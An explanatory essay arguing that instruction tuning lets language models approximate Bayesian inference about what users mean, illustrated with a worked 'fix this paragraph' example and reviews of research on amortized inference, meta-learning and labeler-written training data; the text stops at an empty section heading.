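# Instruction-tuned language models as amortized Bayesian inference over user intent

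## Instructions, intents and Bayes' rule

An instruction-tuned language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a text-generating neural network that its developers have trained to respond to requests. Requests are often vague, but the models often respond sensibly anyway. One explanation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to weigh the different things a person might have meant by some words. Training on many requests paired with good responses might teach a network to approximate that weighing in a single pass, without anyone writing the probabilities down. If so, the same explanation should also predict when the models misinterpret requests.

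### Why a request leaves the matter open

Suppose someone pastes a paragraph into a chat window and types "fix this paragraph". They may want only the commas and verb endings corrected, they may want clumsy prose rewritten, or they may suspect that a date is wrong. People with any of these aims could type the same three words, so the words alone are not enough to tell which aim a person has.

Requests like this are common. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), a release of usage statistics, puts writing among the three leading uses of ChatGPT and lists editing as a typical task at work. People also make these requests for different purposes. In *Making Revisions Understandable*, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) survey research on "edit intentions", the goals behind changes to a text. Researchers often separate surface edits, such as grammar and spelling, from edits that change the meaning,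 such as correcting factual errors. Lan, Zhang and Dragut also list stylistic refinement as a goal.

People leave out the purpose because spelling everything out is tedious and context usually makes it clear. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistic work that treats such underspecification as a common feature of human language. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) give the example "Can you hold that door?" The listener normally knows which door is meant, although the sentence doesn't specify it.

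AI companies have had to write guidance on inferring what users want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, notes that a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, while a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want the content changed. A model can err by reading the first request too literally or the second too liberally. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, includes the extreme case of a user who pastes an error message with no instruction. It also says that a model transforming a text should leave alone whatever the user did not ask to change. That rule is sensible, but it does not settle how to handle "fix this paragraph", because it is unclear what the user wants changed.

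### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The *intent*, z, is what the user wants done, and the request, x, reveals it only in part. Three probabilities matter here.

The *prior*, P(z), is how probable each intent is before anyone reads the request. The *likelihood*, P(x | z), is how probable this wording is, given a user who has that intent. The *posterior*, P(z | x), is how probable each intent is once the request has arrived. Bayes' rule connects them:

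P(z | x) = P(z) × P(x | z) ÷ [ sum over every intent z′ of P(z′) × P(x | z′) ]

The numerator multiplies the prior by the likelihood for one intent. The denominator sums this product over all the intents under consideration, so the posterior probabilities sum to one.

The likelihood is the probability of the words given the intent, which people tend to get backwards. It therefore depends on what else the person might have said. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains a family of models built on this point, in which a listener works out what a speaker meant by asking why the speaker chose those words. In its example, a speaker may use one word to indicate one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue".

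Two objects are blue, so the literal meaning of "blue" doesn't settle which one the speaker meant. But "circle" fits only one object, so the fact that the speaker didn't say it is evidence for the blue square. The model gives a speaker who meant the circle a probability of 2/3 of saying "circle" and 1/3 of saying "blue". For a speaker who meant the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so each has a probability of 1/2. If all the objects were equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 for the blue square and 0.4 for the circle.

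A strong enough prior can reverse this, as Scontras and colleagues point out. With these numbers, the circle ends up more probable than the blue square if its prior probability is more than one and a half times the blue square's.

### "Fix this paragraph", in numbers

The editing request can be treated the same way, with three possible intents: correct only the grammar (G), rewrite for style (S), or correct the facts (F). Suppose that among people who paste in a paragraph for editing, 50% want G, 40% want S and 10% want F, and that the probability of using the words "fix this paragraph" is 0.6 for someone who wants G, 0.3 for S and 0.2 for F. The reasoning behind this ordering is the same as with the blue circle. Someone who wants a new style has other natural things to type, like "make this read better", and someone worried about a date would more likely ask for a check. All six numbers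 are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

The calculation has three steps. Multiply each prior by its likelihood:

- G: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- S: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
- F: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The products add up to 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.44, which is the probability that a person from this population words the request this way, whatever they want. The next step is to divide each product by 0.44.

| Intent | Prior | Likelihood of "fix this paragraph" | Product | Posterior |
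|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only (G) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.682 |
| Rewrite for style (S) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.273 |
| Correct the facts (F) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.045 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.1. They don't have to sum to one, because each describes a different group of people.

The request raises the probability of G from one half to about two thirds, but more than a quarter of the people who type these words want a rewrite. The posterior also depends heavily on the prior. If all three intents had equal priors and the likelihoods stayed the same, the posterior would be 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182, making the facts intent four times as probable as before.

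The example leaves out the pasted paragraph, which is strictly part of the request. A paragraph full of spelling mistakes should raise G further. The example also treats the intents as exclusive, though many people want both their grammar and their style fixed.

### Explicit inference and its price

*Explicit inference* means doing this calculation for each request, from a stated prior and a stated likelihood. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a system called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) that does this. In one of its test settings, a person and a robot move around a grid where coloured keys open coloured doors, and the person wants one of four gems. The person asks for the red key when there are three red keys. CLIPS lists the possible goals and gives each the same prior. For each goal, it computes a joint plan for the person and the robot, then estimates how probable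 the person's moves so far would be under that plan. A language model, which can assign a probability to any sentence, estimates how probable the spoken instruction would be as a partial summary of the plan. CLIPS multiplies each goal's prior by these two probabilities, rescales the results to sum to one, and picks the robot's action with the lowest expected cost. Across 30 such puzzles, it put an average probability of 0.74 on the true goal, against 0.67 for human raters and 0.29 for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that received the rules and a picture of the scene. The comparison with GPT-4V should not carry much weight now, because the model is old and the researchers suspect that it failed on spatial reasoning and planning, which would make its score a poor measure of how well language models infer intent.

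Applying Bayes' rule requires someone to supply the list of intents, the prior and the likelihood. This is manageable in the grid puzzles because there are only four gems, which are assumed to be equally likely, and the likelihood comes from a planning algorithm plus a language model prompted with examples of how people phrase commands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that going through every possibility becomes impractical when there are too many goals, plans and commands, and they suggest sampling the likeliest ones instead.

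Even listing the possible intents is difficult for editing. Lan and colleagues found that researchers keep merging, splitting and renaming the categories of edit intention, and that some published categories come without a definition or an example. An edit can also have several purposes, so a scheme with only five (fluency, formatting, adding information, verification and simplification) allows 31 non-empty combinations, and each would need its own prior and its own likelihood for every possible wording.

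*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how spread out people's wishes are. It used real conversations in which a chatbot had produced a text or a piece of code, and tested whether models could predict the change the user would request next. This amounts to asking for a prior in a specific context. The best of eight models matched the actual request with its first guess in 28% of cases, and with at least one of five guesses in 47%. A fixed list of five popular requests matched it in 17%.

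Much of the difficulty came from requests that brought in new information. The best model's five-guess score was 18% on these requests and 57% on the rest. For example, one user had an email about a training session polished, then wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting. No list of intents written in advance would include that one. The scores do overstate the problem for a coarse choice like G, S or F, because a guess counted only if it matched every detail of the real request, and some of the misses must have happened because the models predicted poorly. Still, writing down a prior over editing requests would take a very long time.

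### What a language model does instead

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. *Pretraining* sets the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, using a very large body of text. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) gives the usual objective, which is the sum, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum smaller. A token that had probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one that had probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase it much more. The trained network continues text. After "fix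 this paragraph" it might produce a corrected paragraph, but it might equally well produce the next remark in a teacher's list of comments, since documents continue in both ways.

*Instruction tuning* is further training of that network on instructions paired with responses. The objective is nearly the same, except that the standard version counts only the response's tokens towards the sum, so the network is trained to predict a response given a request but not to predict the request itself. Shi also tested a variant that counts the instruction's tokens, and found that it helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when examples were few. One well-known dataset has about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and another has more than a million. Those who favour small datasets argue that a model acquires nearly all its abilities in pretraining and that tuning mostly adjusts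 style. If they are right, what a network has learned about what people mean by their requests may come largely from pretraining. Developers usually add a later stage in which people compare pairs of responses and training favours the ones they prefer.

In the standard recipe, no one labels requests with their intents. A training example for "fix this paragraph" contains those words, the paragraph and one response. It doesn't include G, S or F, or the probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. The trained model takes the request and generates a response token by token.

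Such a model can be made to list possible readings of a request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) prompts a model to give up to five interpretations of a question, with an answer to each, and also trains a model to respond this way. This makes the inference only partly explicit. The model writes out the interpretations, but it isn't prompted for a prior or a likelihood, and the list comes from the same kind of network that would otherwise have answered directly.

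Without such prompting, a model may not weigh possible intents at all, and any weighing it does is not visible in its response. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise a query as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when given the query alone. If a model answers with a single best guess, it leaves its assumption about what the user meant unstated.

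*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. This behaviour was fragile. Prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. The 41.1% figure cannot show that a model weighs possible intents, because a model that always did what most people want would also meet many unstated requirements without computing anything like a posterior.

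A system can get from "fix this paragraph" to an edited paragraph by calculating with the table above or by applying a learned function from text to text. A network trained on enough requests, and on responses that suited the people who made them, might learn a function that gives the same result as the calculation without storing the 0.682, 0.273 and 0.045. Researchers call this kind of learned shortcut *amortized inference*, because the work of inference goes into training once and each new case then takes little computation. Does instruction tuning produce a mapping that amounts to the same inference as Bayes' rule, or one that only gives similar results on the most common requests?

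## Amortized inference and why prediction training approximates it

Amortizing computation means spreading it over many uses. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines *amortized inference* broadly, as using earlier solutions or other pre-computation to solve later inference problems faster. In machine learning, the term now usually has a narrower meaning, as in *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), where a learned function replaces the separate posterior calculation for each new case. Under some assumptions, training a network to predict is enough to produce such a function, and the proof is only a few lines long.

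### Doing the work in advance

The idea of amortized inference came from a puzzle about human perception, which often looks like Bayesian inference in a complicated model. That kind of inference is slow on a computer, yet people recognise words and objects within a few hundred milliseconds. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, suggested that people and robots rarely need to solve an inference problem from scratch, because they face many similar problems and can do part of the work in advance and reuse it.

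A probabilistic model normally generates observations from causes. Stuhlmüller and colleagues learned to infer causes from observations by drawing many complete samples from the model and counting how often each cause occurred with each observation. In the editing example, 10,000 people from the invented population would include 5,000 who want grammar corrected, 4,000 who want a rewrite and 1,000 who want the facts corrected. Under the earlier likelihoods, 3,000 of the first group, 1,200 of the second and 200 of the third type "fix this paragraph", for a total of 4,400. Counting alone therefore shows that 3,000 ÷ 4,400 = 0.682 of the people who type these words want grammar corrected, which matches the posterior in the table.

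Stuhlmüller and colleagues proved that such estimates converge on the exact conditional probabilities as the number of samples grows. With finitely many samples the estimates can be biased, so they used them only to propose answers inside a standard sampling algorithm, which accepts or rejects each proposal. In one test, they trained the system on 10 inference problems in a network of 120 yes-or-no variables and then gave it a different problem. The learned proposals did worse than ordinary sampling after little training, but reached accurate answers sooner after more. A network that answers in a single pass has no accept-or-reject step to correct its errors, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the learned function.

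In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested whether people reuse inferences in this way. They showed 146 participants a small hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 otherwise. One question was about a middle-ranking officer, given whether that officer's two subordinates had defected. A harder question was about the general, given what those two subordinates and the other middle-ranking officer had done. The easier answer can be an intermediate step in working out the harder one.

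Half the participants answered the easier question first, and half answered it afterwards. In the first group, Gershman and Goodman could partly predict a person's answer to the harder question by applying Bayes' rule to that person's answer to the easier one (a correlation of 0.28). In the second group they could not (−0.11, not statistically different from zero). A control question with the same structure, but no matching easier question, showed no link in either group. In a second experiment, people who had already answered the easier question were also faster on the harder one, relative to the control. A correlation of 0.28 is weak, and reusing one intermediate answer within six questions is very different from training a network on millions of examples, but the experiment supports the claim that people don't start every inference from scratch.

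Gershman and Goodman contrast amortized inference with two alternatives. One is a *memoryless* algorithm, which goes back to the prior and the likelihood for every query, so answering the same question twice takes twice the computation. The explicit calculation for "fix this paragraph" is memoryless. The other alternative stores past cases and answers a new query by averaging the most similar ones. A table of past editing requests would have no entry for a paragraph nobody has pasted before, but a trained network still computes an output for it. That output may be good if the network has learned, for example, that spelling mistakes make the grammar intent more probable.

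Inference can also fall between a single pass and a full calculation. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on vision, describes the two as ends of a continuum and notes that the one-pass answer is generally somewhat less accurate than the best answer repeated refinement could find. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering probably fall between the two.

### The predictor with the lowest log loss

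Suppose each training case is generated by drawing a hidden task z from P(z), then a context x from P(x | z), then an outcome y from P(y | x, z). In the editing example, z is the intent, x is the request and its paragraph, and y is the response. The network receives x but never z, and assigns each possible outcome a probability q(y | x). Its *log loss* on the case is −log q(y | x), which language-model training sums over tokens.

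The *posterior predictive* is the average of the outcome distributions for each task, weighted by the posterior:

P(y | x) = sum over every z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Now hold the context x fixed. The outcomes that follow this context in the training data come from a mixture of tasks, in the proportions P(z | x), so their frequencies are exactly P(y | x). The network's expected loss in this context is therefore

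sum over every y of P(y | x) × [ −log q(y | x) ]

A predictor that output P(y | x) itself would have the same expression with P in place of q. Subtracting its loss from the network's leaves

sum over every y of P(y | x) × log [ P(y | x) ÷ q(y | x) ]

This is the *KL divergence* of q from P, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. It is never negative, because the natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q ÷ P shows that the sum of P × log(q ÷ P) is at most the sum of (q − P), which is at most zero because the probabilities in each distribution add up to one. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q equals P for every outcome.

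Averaging over contexts completes the proof:

expected loss of q − expected loss of P = average over x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) )

The posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss, and any other predictor's excess loss equals its average KL divergence from the posterior predictive. Statisticians had a version of this result by the 1970s. For a trained network, the excess loss is the *amortization error*. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) similarly splits a predictor's expected squared error into its squared distance from the Bayesian prediction and a part that comes from real uncertainty about the task, which no predictor can remove.

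If each intent leads to one kind of response (a correction, a rewrite or a fact check), the posterior predictive for "fix this paragraph" gives the three responses the same probabilities that the posterior gives the three intents. Here are the expected losses of three predictors on this request, in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

| Predictor | Correction | Rewrite | Fact check | Expected log loss | Excess |
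|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.682 | 0.273 | 0.045 | 0.756 | 0 |
| Prior only, ignoring the wording | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.827 | 0.071 |
| Almost always the commonest response | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.479 | 0.723 |

Even the best predictor has a loss of 0.756, because the request leaves the intent open. The third predictor would look competent to most users, since most of them want a correction, but its loss is nearly twice as high. At least in training, log loss therefore separates a network that weighs the intents from one that has only learned the most popular response.

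The argument also applies to long responses, because the log loss of a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) state the theorem that the total excess loss equals the KL divergence between the true distribution of sequences and the network's. Each next-token prediction then approximates the posterior predictive given all the text so far.

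The theorem concerns only the network's outputs, not whether it stores the posterior internally. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) likewise describe their claim in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* as one about the function from inputs to outputs. They also set aside a different use of "Bayesian", in which the uncertainty is over the network's weights.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof identifies the best possible function, but a real network may never reach it. The result applies only if the network has enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, training converges to it, and the test cases come from the training distribution. The last condition is needed because the excess loss is an average over training contexts. A context that never occurs in training contributes nothing to that average, so the theorem does not constrain the network's output there. A rare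 context contributes very little, and measurements of amortization error give evidence about how networks behave in such contexts.

Small experiments can test the first two assumptions because researchers can choose tasks with a known correct answer. In one task from Agarwal and colleagues, each sequence comes from a new secret shuffle of 20 symbols, and the network is given symbols paired with their shuffled partners. For a symbol that has not yet appeared in the sequence, the correct prediction gives equal probability to every unused partner. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible shuffles and the training set had 100,000, so the network could not have memorised the answers. A 2.7-million-weight transformer, the type of network used in current language models, came within an average KL divergence of 0.0008 nats of the correct prediction for unseen symbols.

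The right loss function is not enough, because the type of network also matters. In another task, two networks trained on the same objective read 16 arbitrary pairs and then had to recall the partner of a given item. The transformer got every answer right. The LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, scored 0.5%, which is chance.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found a task on which transformers also fail. Half the training sequences followed a rotation, which maps each number from 0 to 15 to itself plus a fixed amount, wrapping around at 16. The other half followed a random shuffle. Bayes' rule gives the rotation a probability of 0.938 after two input-output pairs that fit one, and 0.995 after three. When the tokens were ordinary numbers, a small transformer learned to predict nearly correctly,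 and the uncertainty in its predictions was off by 0.12 bits on average.

The researchers then renamed the tokens at random in each sequence and put a key to the new names at the start. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the names are, but the network's average error rose to 1.28 bits. Making the network 112 times larger didn't fix this. The network succeeded when the researchers used the same random renaming for every sequence, so the unfamiliar names alone didn't cause the failure. When the renaming changed with each sequence, the network had to read the key and do arithmetic with it in the same pass, and it didn't learn to do both.

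Genewein and colleagues argue that models will get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. The theorem guarantees this if improvement means lower log loss on the training distribution, but the renaming task is a counterexample to the claim that larger models get closer.

### Learning from many tasks

*Meta-learning* trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. In memory-based meta-learning, the weights stay fixed after training, and the network adapts by storing information in memory as it reads. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) recasts this procedure as amortized Bayesian prediction.

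The training loop resets the network's memory, draws a task from the prior, and generates a sequence from that task one item at a time. The network predicts each item before seeing it, and the loop records the log loss. After a batch of sequences, the loop adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, then repeats. The loss depends only on the sequences, not on which task produced them, so a network can only do well by using the earlier items to work out what is likely to come next.

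Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as "Bayes-filtered". Among training sequences that begin in the same way, the underlying tasks occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule assigns, for the same reason that 68.2% of the people who typed "fix this paragraph" wanted grammar corrections. The next items in these sequences are therefore samples from the posterior predictive distribution, and a network that fits their frequencies is fitting the result of a Bayesian update that nobody had to compute.

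Their simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand. After n tosses with h heads, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so two heads in three tosses give 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so an ideal predictor only has to store the number of heads and the number of tails, and it is in the same state after heads-tails as after tails-heads. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 memory cells on sequences of 10 tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts from the counts, although the network had not been programmed to count.

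The network learns its prior from the coins it is trained on, so its predictions can be wrong when the coins change. Suppose that in use there are only two kinds of coin, equally common, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. After five heads in a row, the correct probability of another head is just under 0.8. A network trained on uniformly distributed biases would give 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.857, because it applies Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong prior. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on uniformly distributed biases and tried to adapt them to this two-coin mixture. They found that no prompt could do this optimally, even one made of input vectors that don't correspond to any token, but that further training of the weights could succeed.

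Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimum. They also warn that accuracy on situations absent from training, especially longer sequences, depends on how well the network generalises. The coin is an easy case because so many histories are equivalent. When each history must be treated differently, the number of cases a network must learn can grow exponentially with sequence length.

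### Comparing trained networks with Bayesian ones

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks for which the ideal behaviour could be computed. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin example, with two-valued, many-valued or continuous outcomes. The other four were *two-armed bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying both against sticking with the one that seems better. The researchers trained ten LSTM networks on each task, with episodes of 20 steps.

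For the prediction tasks, the researchers gave the network and the Bayesian predictor the same observations and summed the KL divergences between their predictions. For the bandits, they compared the rewards earned, since several strategies can be equally good. By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal. Networks that started from different random weights also ended up behaving alike. The bandit results are not a direct test of the log-loss theorem, because those networks were trained to maximise reward.

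Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal structure, using the notion of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that the two move through matching states and give matching outputs. Exact matches are unrealistic for networks with continuous memories, so the researchers trained a small extra network to translate the states, then measured how closely the translated states and the resulting outputs agreed. They did this in both directions.

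The Bayesian agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks did not always simulate the Bayesian agents accurately. The likely reason is that the networks retain more information than prediction requires, which the loss does not penalize. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same state for a Bayesian predictor. If the LSTM represents them as two states, both map to the one Bayesian state, but that state has no unique mapping back.

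On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often scored well on the match between states, which is a reason for caution about claims that a network "contains" a posterior. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives each history its own distinct state, from which a translator can recover almost anything. The match between outputs is therefore more informative. In all 14 tasks, a good solution was available and training reached it, which confirms that the theorem's assumptions can hold together in practice for small networks on simple tasks. Separate experiments address how far this is true of language models.

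### Turning the theorem into a recipe

If prediction training approximates Bayesian inference under whatever prior generated the data, then one can choose a prior and generate training data from it. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) does this with *prior-data fitted networks*. The user writes a program that makes up datasets, for example by picking a random curve and reading off some points. A transformer is trained with log loss to predict hidden values in each dataset from the rest. After training on many invented datasets, the network takes a real one as input and returns predictions in a single pass.

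The context is now an entire dataset, but the theorem is the same, and Müller and colleagues prove it for this setting. The method needs only samples, whereas most other approximations need a formula for the probability, or at least the relative probability, of a task and its data. This matters for chatbot requests because people write them without being able to say how likely their wording was.

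The first test used Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The network's averages and confidence ranges were nearly identical to the exact ones, and they got closer as it trained on more invented datasets. The second test made properties such as the smoothness of the curves uncertain, which removes the exact formula. Log loss could still rank the methods by how close they came to the true answer, because it differs from KL divergence only by a constant. The network came closer than two standard approximations. Excluding training time, it was also more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

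The best-known descendant is TabPFN, which predicts missing entries in tables. According to *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for wider use of such networks, TabPFN does better in 5 seconds on tables of up to 10,000 examples than any rival method did with 4 hours of tuning. Instruction tuning lacks the explicit prior that helps make this work. In a prior-data fitted network, the program that generated the training data spells out the prior.

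A readable prior may still be unsuitable for the problem at hand. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well its training prior matches the problem, and that symmetries in the network's design don't guarantee correct inference when the tasks change. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* cites work on estimating causal effects, where an unsuitable training prior can leave a bias that persists however large the dataset in the context gets.

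### A speaker trained to skip the reasoning

Amortized inference has also been applied to language. The Rational Speech Act calculation is easy with the three objects and four words of the blue-square example, but with a real vocabulary there are far too many alternative sentences to consider. In *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, White, Mu and Goodman (2020) trained a network to produce descriptions without going through the alternatives.

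White and colleagues used a game in which a speaker sees three images and must describe one so that a listener picks it out. The full calculation scores every possible description by the probability that the listener picks the right image, minus a small penalty for length. The amortized speaker is a network that produces a description directly from the images. Training adjusts it to raise the probability that a second network, the listener, picks the right image from the description. They then tested the speaker with listeners it had not trained with.

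In a game with patches of colour and descriptions written by people, the amortized speaker led these listeners to the right patch 94% of the time, the best score of any speaker tested. A plain captioning network given only the target reached 67%. In a simpler game with coloured shapes, where the full calculation was feasible, the amortized speaker came close to it and was as quick as the captioning network. It mentioned colour or shape mainly when the listener needed to know it. When tested on colours or shapes that had never been targets in training, it came closer to the full calculation than any other learned speaker. However, some of its English descriptions were so odd that White and colleagues could not say whether a person would understand them.

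The parallel with instruction tuning is imperfect. This speaker chooses words for a known meaning, whereas a chatbot has to infer the meaning from the words. The speaker was also trained for listener success rather than to minimize log loss on human text. White and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the descriptions in the data, which is much closer to how language models learn. That network communicated less well and coped poorly with new combinations. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a match to the training data's descriptions, and only on familiar cases. But it is a reason not to assume that a network will learn the reasoning behind people's words just by predicting them. White and colleagues thought that even with the more successful speaker, very unfamiliar situations might require the full calculation.

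## The argument that instruction tuning teaches inference about intent

Small networks trained to predict have learned to approximate Bayesian inference about a hidden task. Concluding from this that chatbots infer what their users want takes an argument with five premises:

1. Training pairs come from a joint distribution over intents, requests and responses. Someone has an intent z, words a request x, and a response y follows.
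2. The response reflects the intent of the person who made the request.
3. Of all predictors, the posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss.
4. Instruction tuning brings the network close to that minimum.
5. A network that is close to the minimum is inferring the user's intent.

The premise about log loss is the theorem from the previous section, which holds for any data. The other premises depend on how developers collect data and train models, and on what it means to infer an intent.

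### The distribution behind the pairs

Any collection of training pairs has a joint distribution, which can always be described with a hidden variable. But the distribution of the training set may differ a lot from what users send.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with responses by contractors, called labelers. Labelers also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts, because people did not often send instructions to the regular GPT-3 models. For some prompts, labelers could make up any task, as long as the tasks were diverse. A labeler who is trying to vary the tasks may write a rare request as readily as a common one, which flattens the prior. In the editing example, equal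 priors made the facts intent four times as probable.

The distribution of training data can matter more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of standard language-processing tasks phrased as instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the FLAN model's output over that of the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations only 29.8% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to public datasets' focus on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

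### Whose intent the responses reflect

Suppose first that everyone who types "fix this paragraph" also writes the response they would like. They know their own intent, so their responses are corrections, rewrites and fact checks in the proportions 0.682, 0.273 and 0.045. A network that minimizes log loss on these pairs of prompts and responses learns the posterior over intent for the people who wrote them.

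Now suppose a labeler writes the response. The labeler sees the request but not the intent, makes a guess g, and responds to that guess. If L(g | x) is the probability that a labeler who reads x guesses g, the training data follow

P(y | x) = sum over every g of L(g | x) × P(y | x, g)

The user's intent z does not appear in this formula. For a given request, the response depends only on the labeler's guess, so the network learns how labelers guess, whether or not their guesses match P(z | x). The three cases below show what the best predictor would output after "fix this paragraph" and its expected log loss on the training data.

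| Who writes the responses | Correction | Rewrite | Fact check | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 0.682 | 0.273 | 0.045 | 0.756 |
| Labelers who always pick the likeliest intent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelers who think the intents equally common, and guess in proportion | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.995 |

Labelers who always pick the likeliest intent produce the most predictable data, so the network's loss on this request could fall to zero even while 32% of users got an edit they didn't want. Conscientious labelers have good reason to work this way. Always picking grammar suits 68% of these users, while guessing in proportion to the correct posterior suits only 54% (0.682² + 0.273² + 0.045²).

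Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to infer as best they could what each prompt's writer wanted, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. They acknowledge that the labelers, who were not the users, could interpret a prompt differently from what the user meant. Skipping also removes some of the requests for which the posterior is most spread out, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

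Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high. But agreement can't show that labelers understood the users. A team that always read "fix this paragraph" as a request for grammar correction would agree every time and still misread what nearly a third of users wanted. These were one company's practices in 2022, but the formula applies whenever one person answers another's request without knowing the intent behind it.

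When another model, the teacher, writes the responses, the best predictor of them is the teacher's own distribution over responses. If the teacher learned from labelers, the student learns the labelers' guesses about intent indirectly, along with the teacher's mistakes. A developer who keeps only the teacher's most probable response to each request removes the other readings of that request from the training data.

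Sometimes the training data involves no users. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) uses a version of the Alpaca dataset, which has 52,000 pairs. An automated method generated the instructions, and GPT-4 wrote the responses. No user intent lies behind these requests, so the "prior" is whatever mix of tasks the generating method tends to produce.

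*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) points out that model-written responses also mix the knowledge a model gained in pretraining with its ability to follow instructions. Its method suppresses the pretrained knowledge while the teacher generates responses, and tuning on those responses worked better. The method may teach instruction following more cleanly, but it doesn't give the teacher any new information about what users mean.

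The premise that responses reflect the user's intent therefore holds when people answer their own requests, but otherwise only to the extent that the writer guesses the intent correctly. A developer could make the training data reflect intent more accurately by asking users afterwards what they had wanted, or by training on the edits they finally accepted.

### How close training comes to the minimum

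Researchers could measure amortization error on coins and shuffles because they knew the exact posterior predictive, but nobody knows it for real editing requests. If a network's loss on "fix this paragraph" were 0.9, that might mean the network predicts badly or that people who type these words want very different things. Researchers would need many independent responses to the same request to tell which.

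There is also evidence that developers move away from the minimum on purpose. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes, although their models began to overfit after the first, as measured by log loss on held-out examples. They continued because more passes improved both people's ratings of the outputs and the scores from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. They chose the final version by its reward model score.

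In the theorem's terms, amortization error on new requests grew while people liked the results better. A network in this state may still rank grammar above style and style above facts, but the theorem gives no reason to expect 0.682 for grammar. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, optimizes yet another objective.

### Different intents behind the same responses

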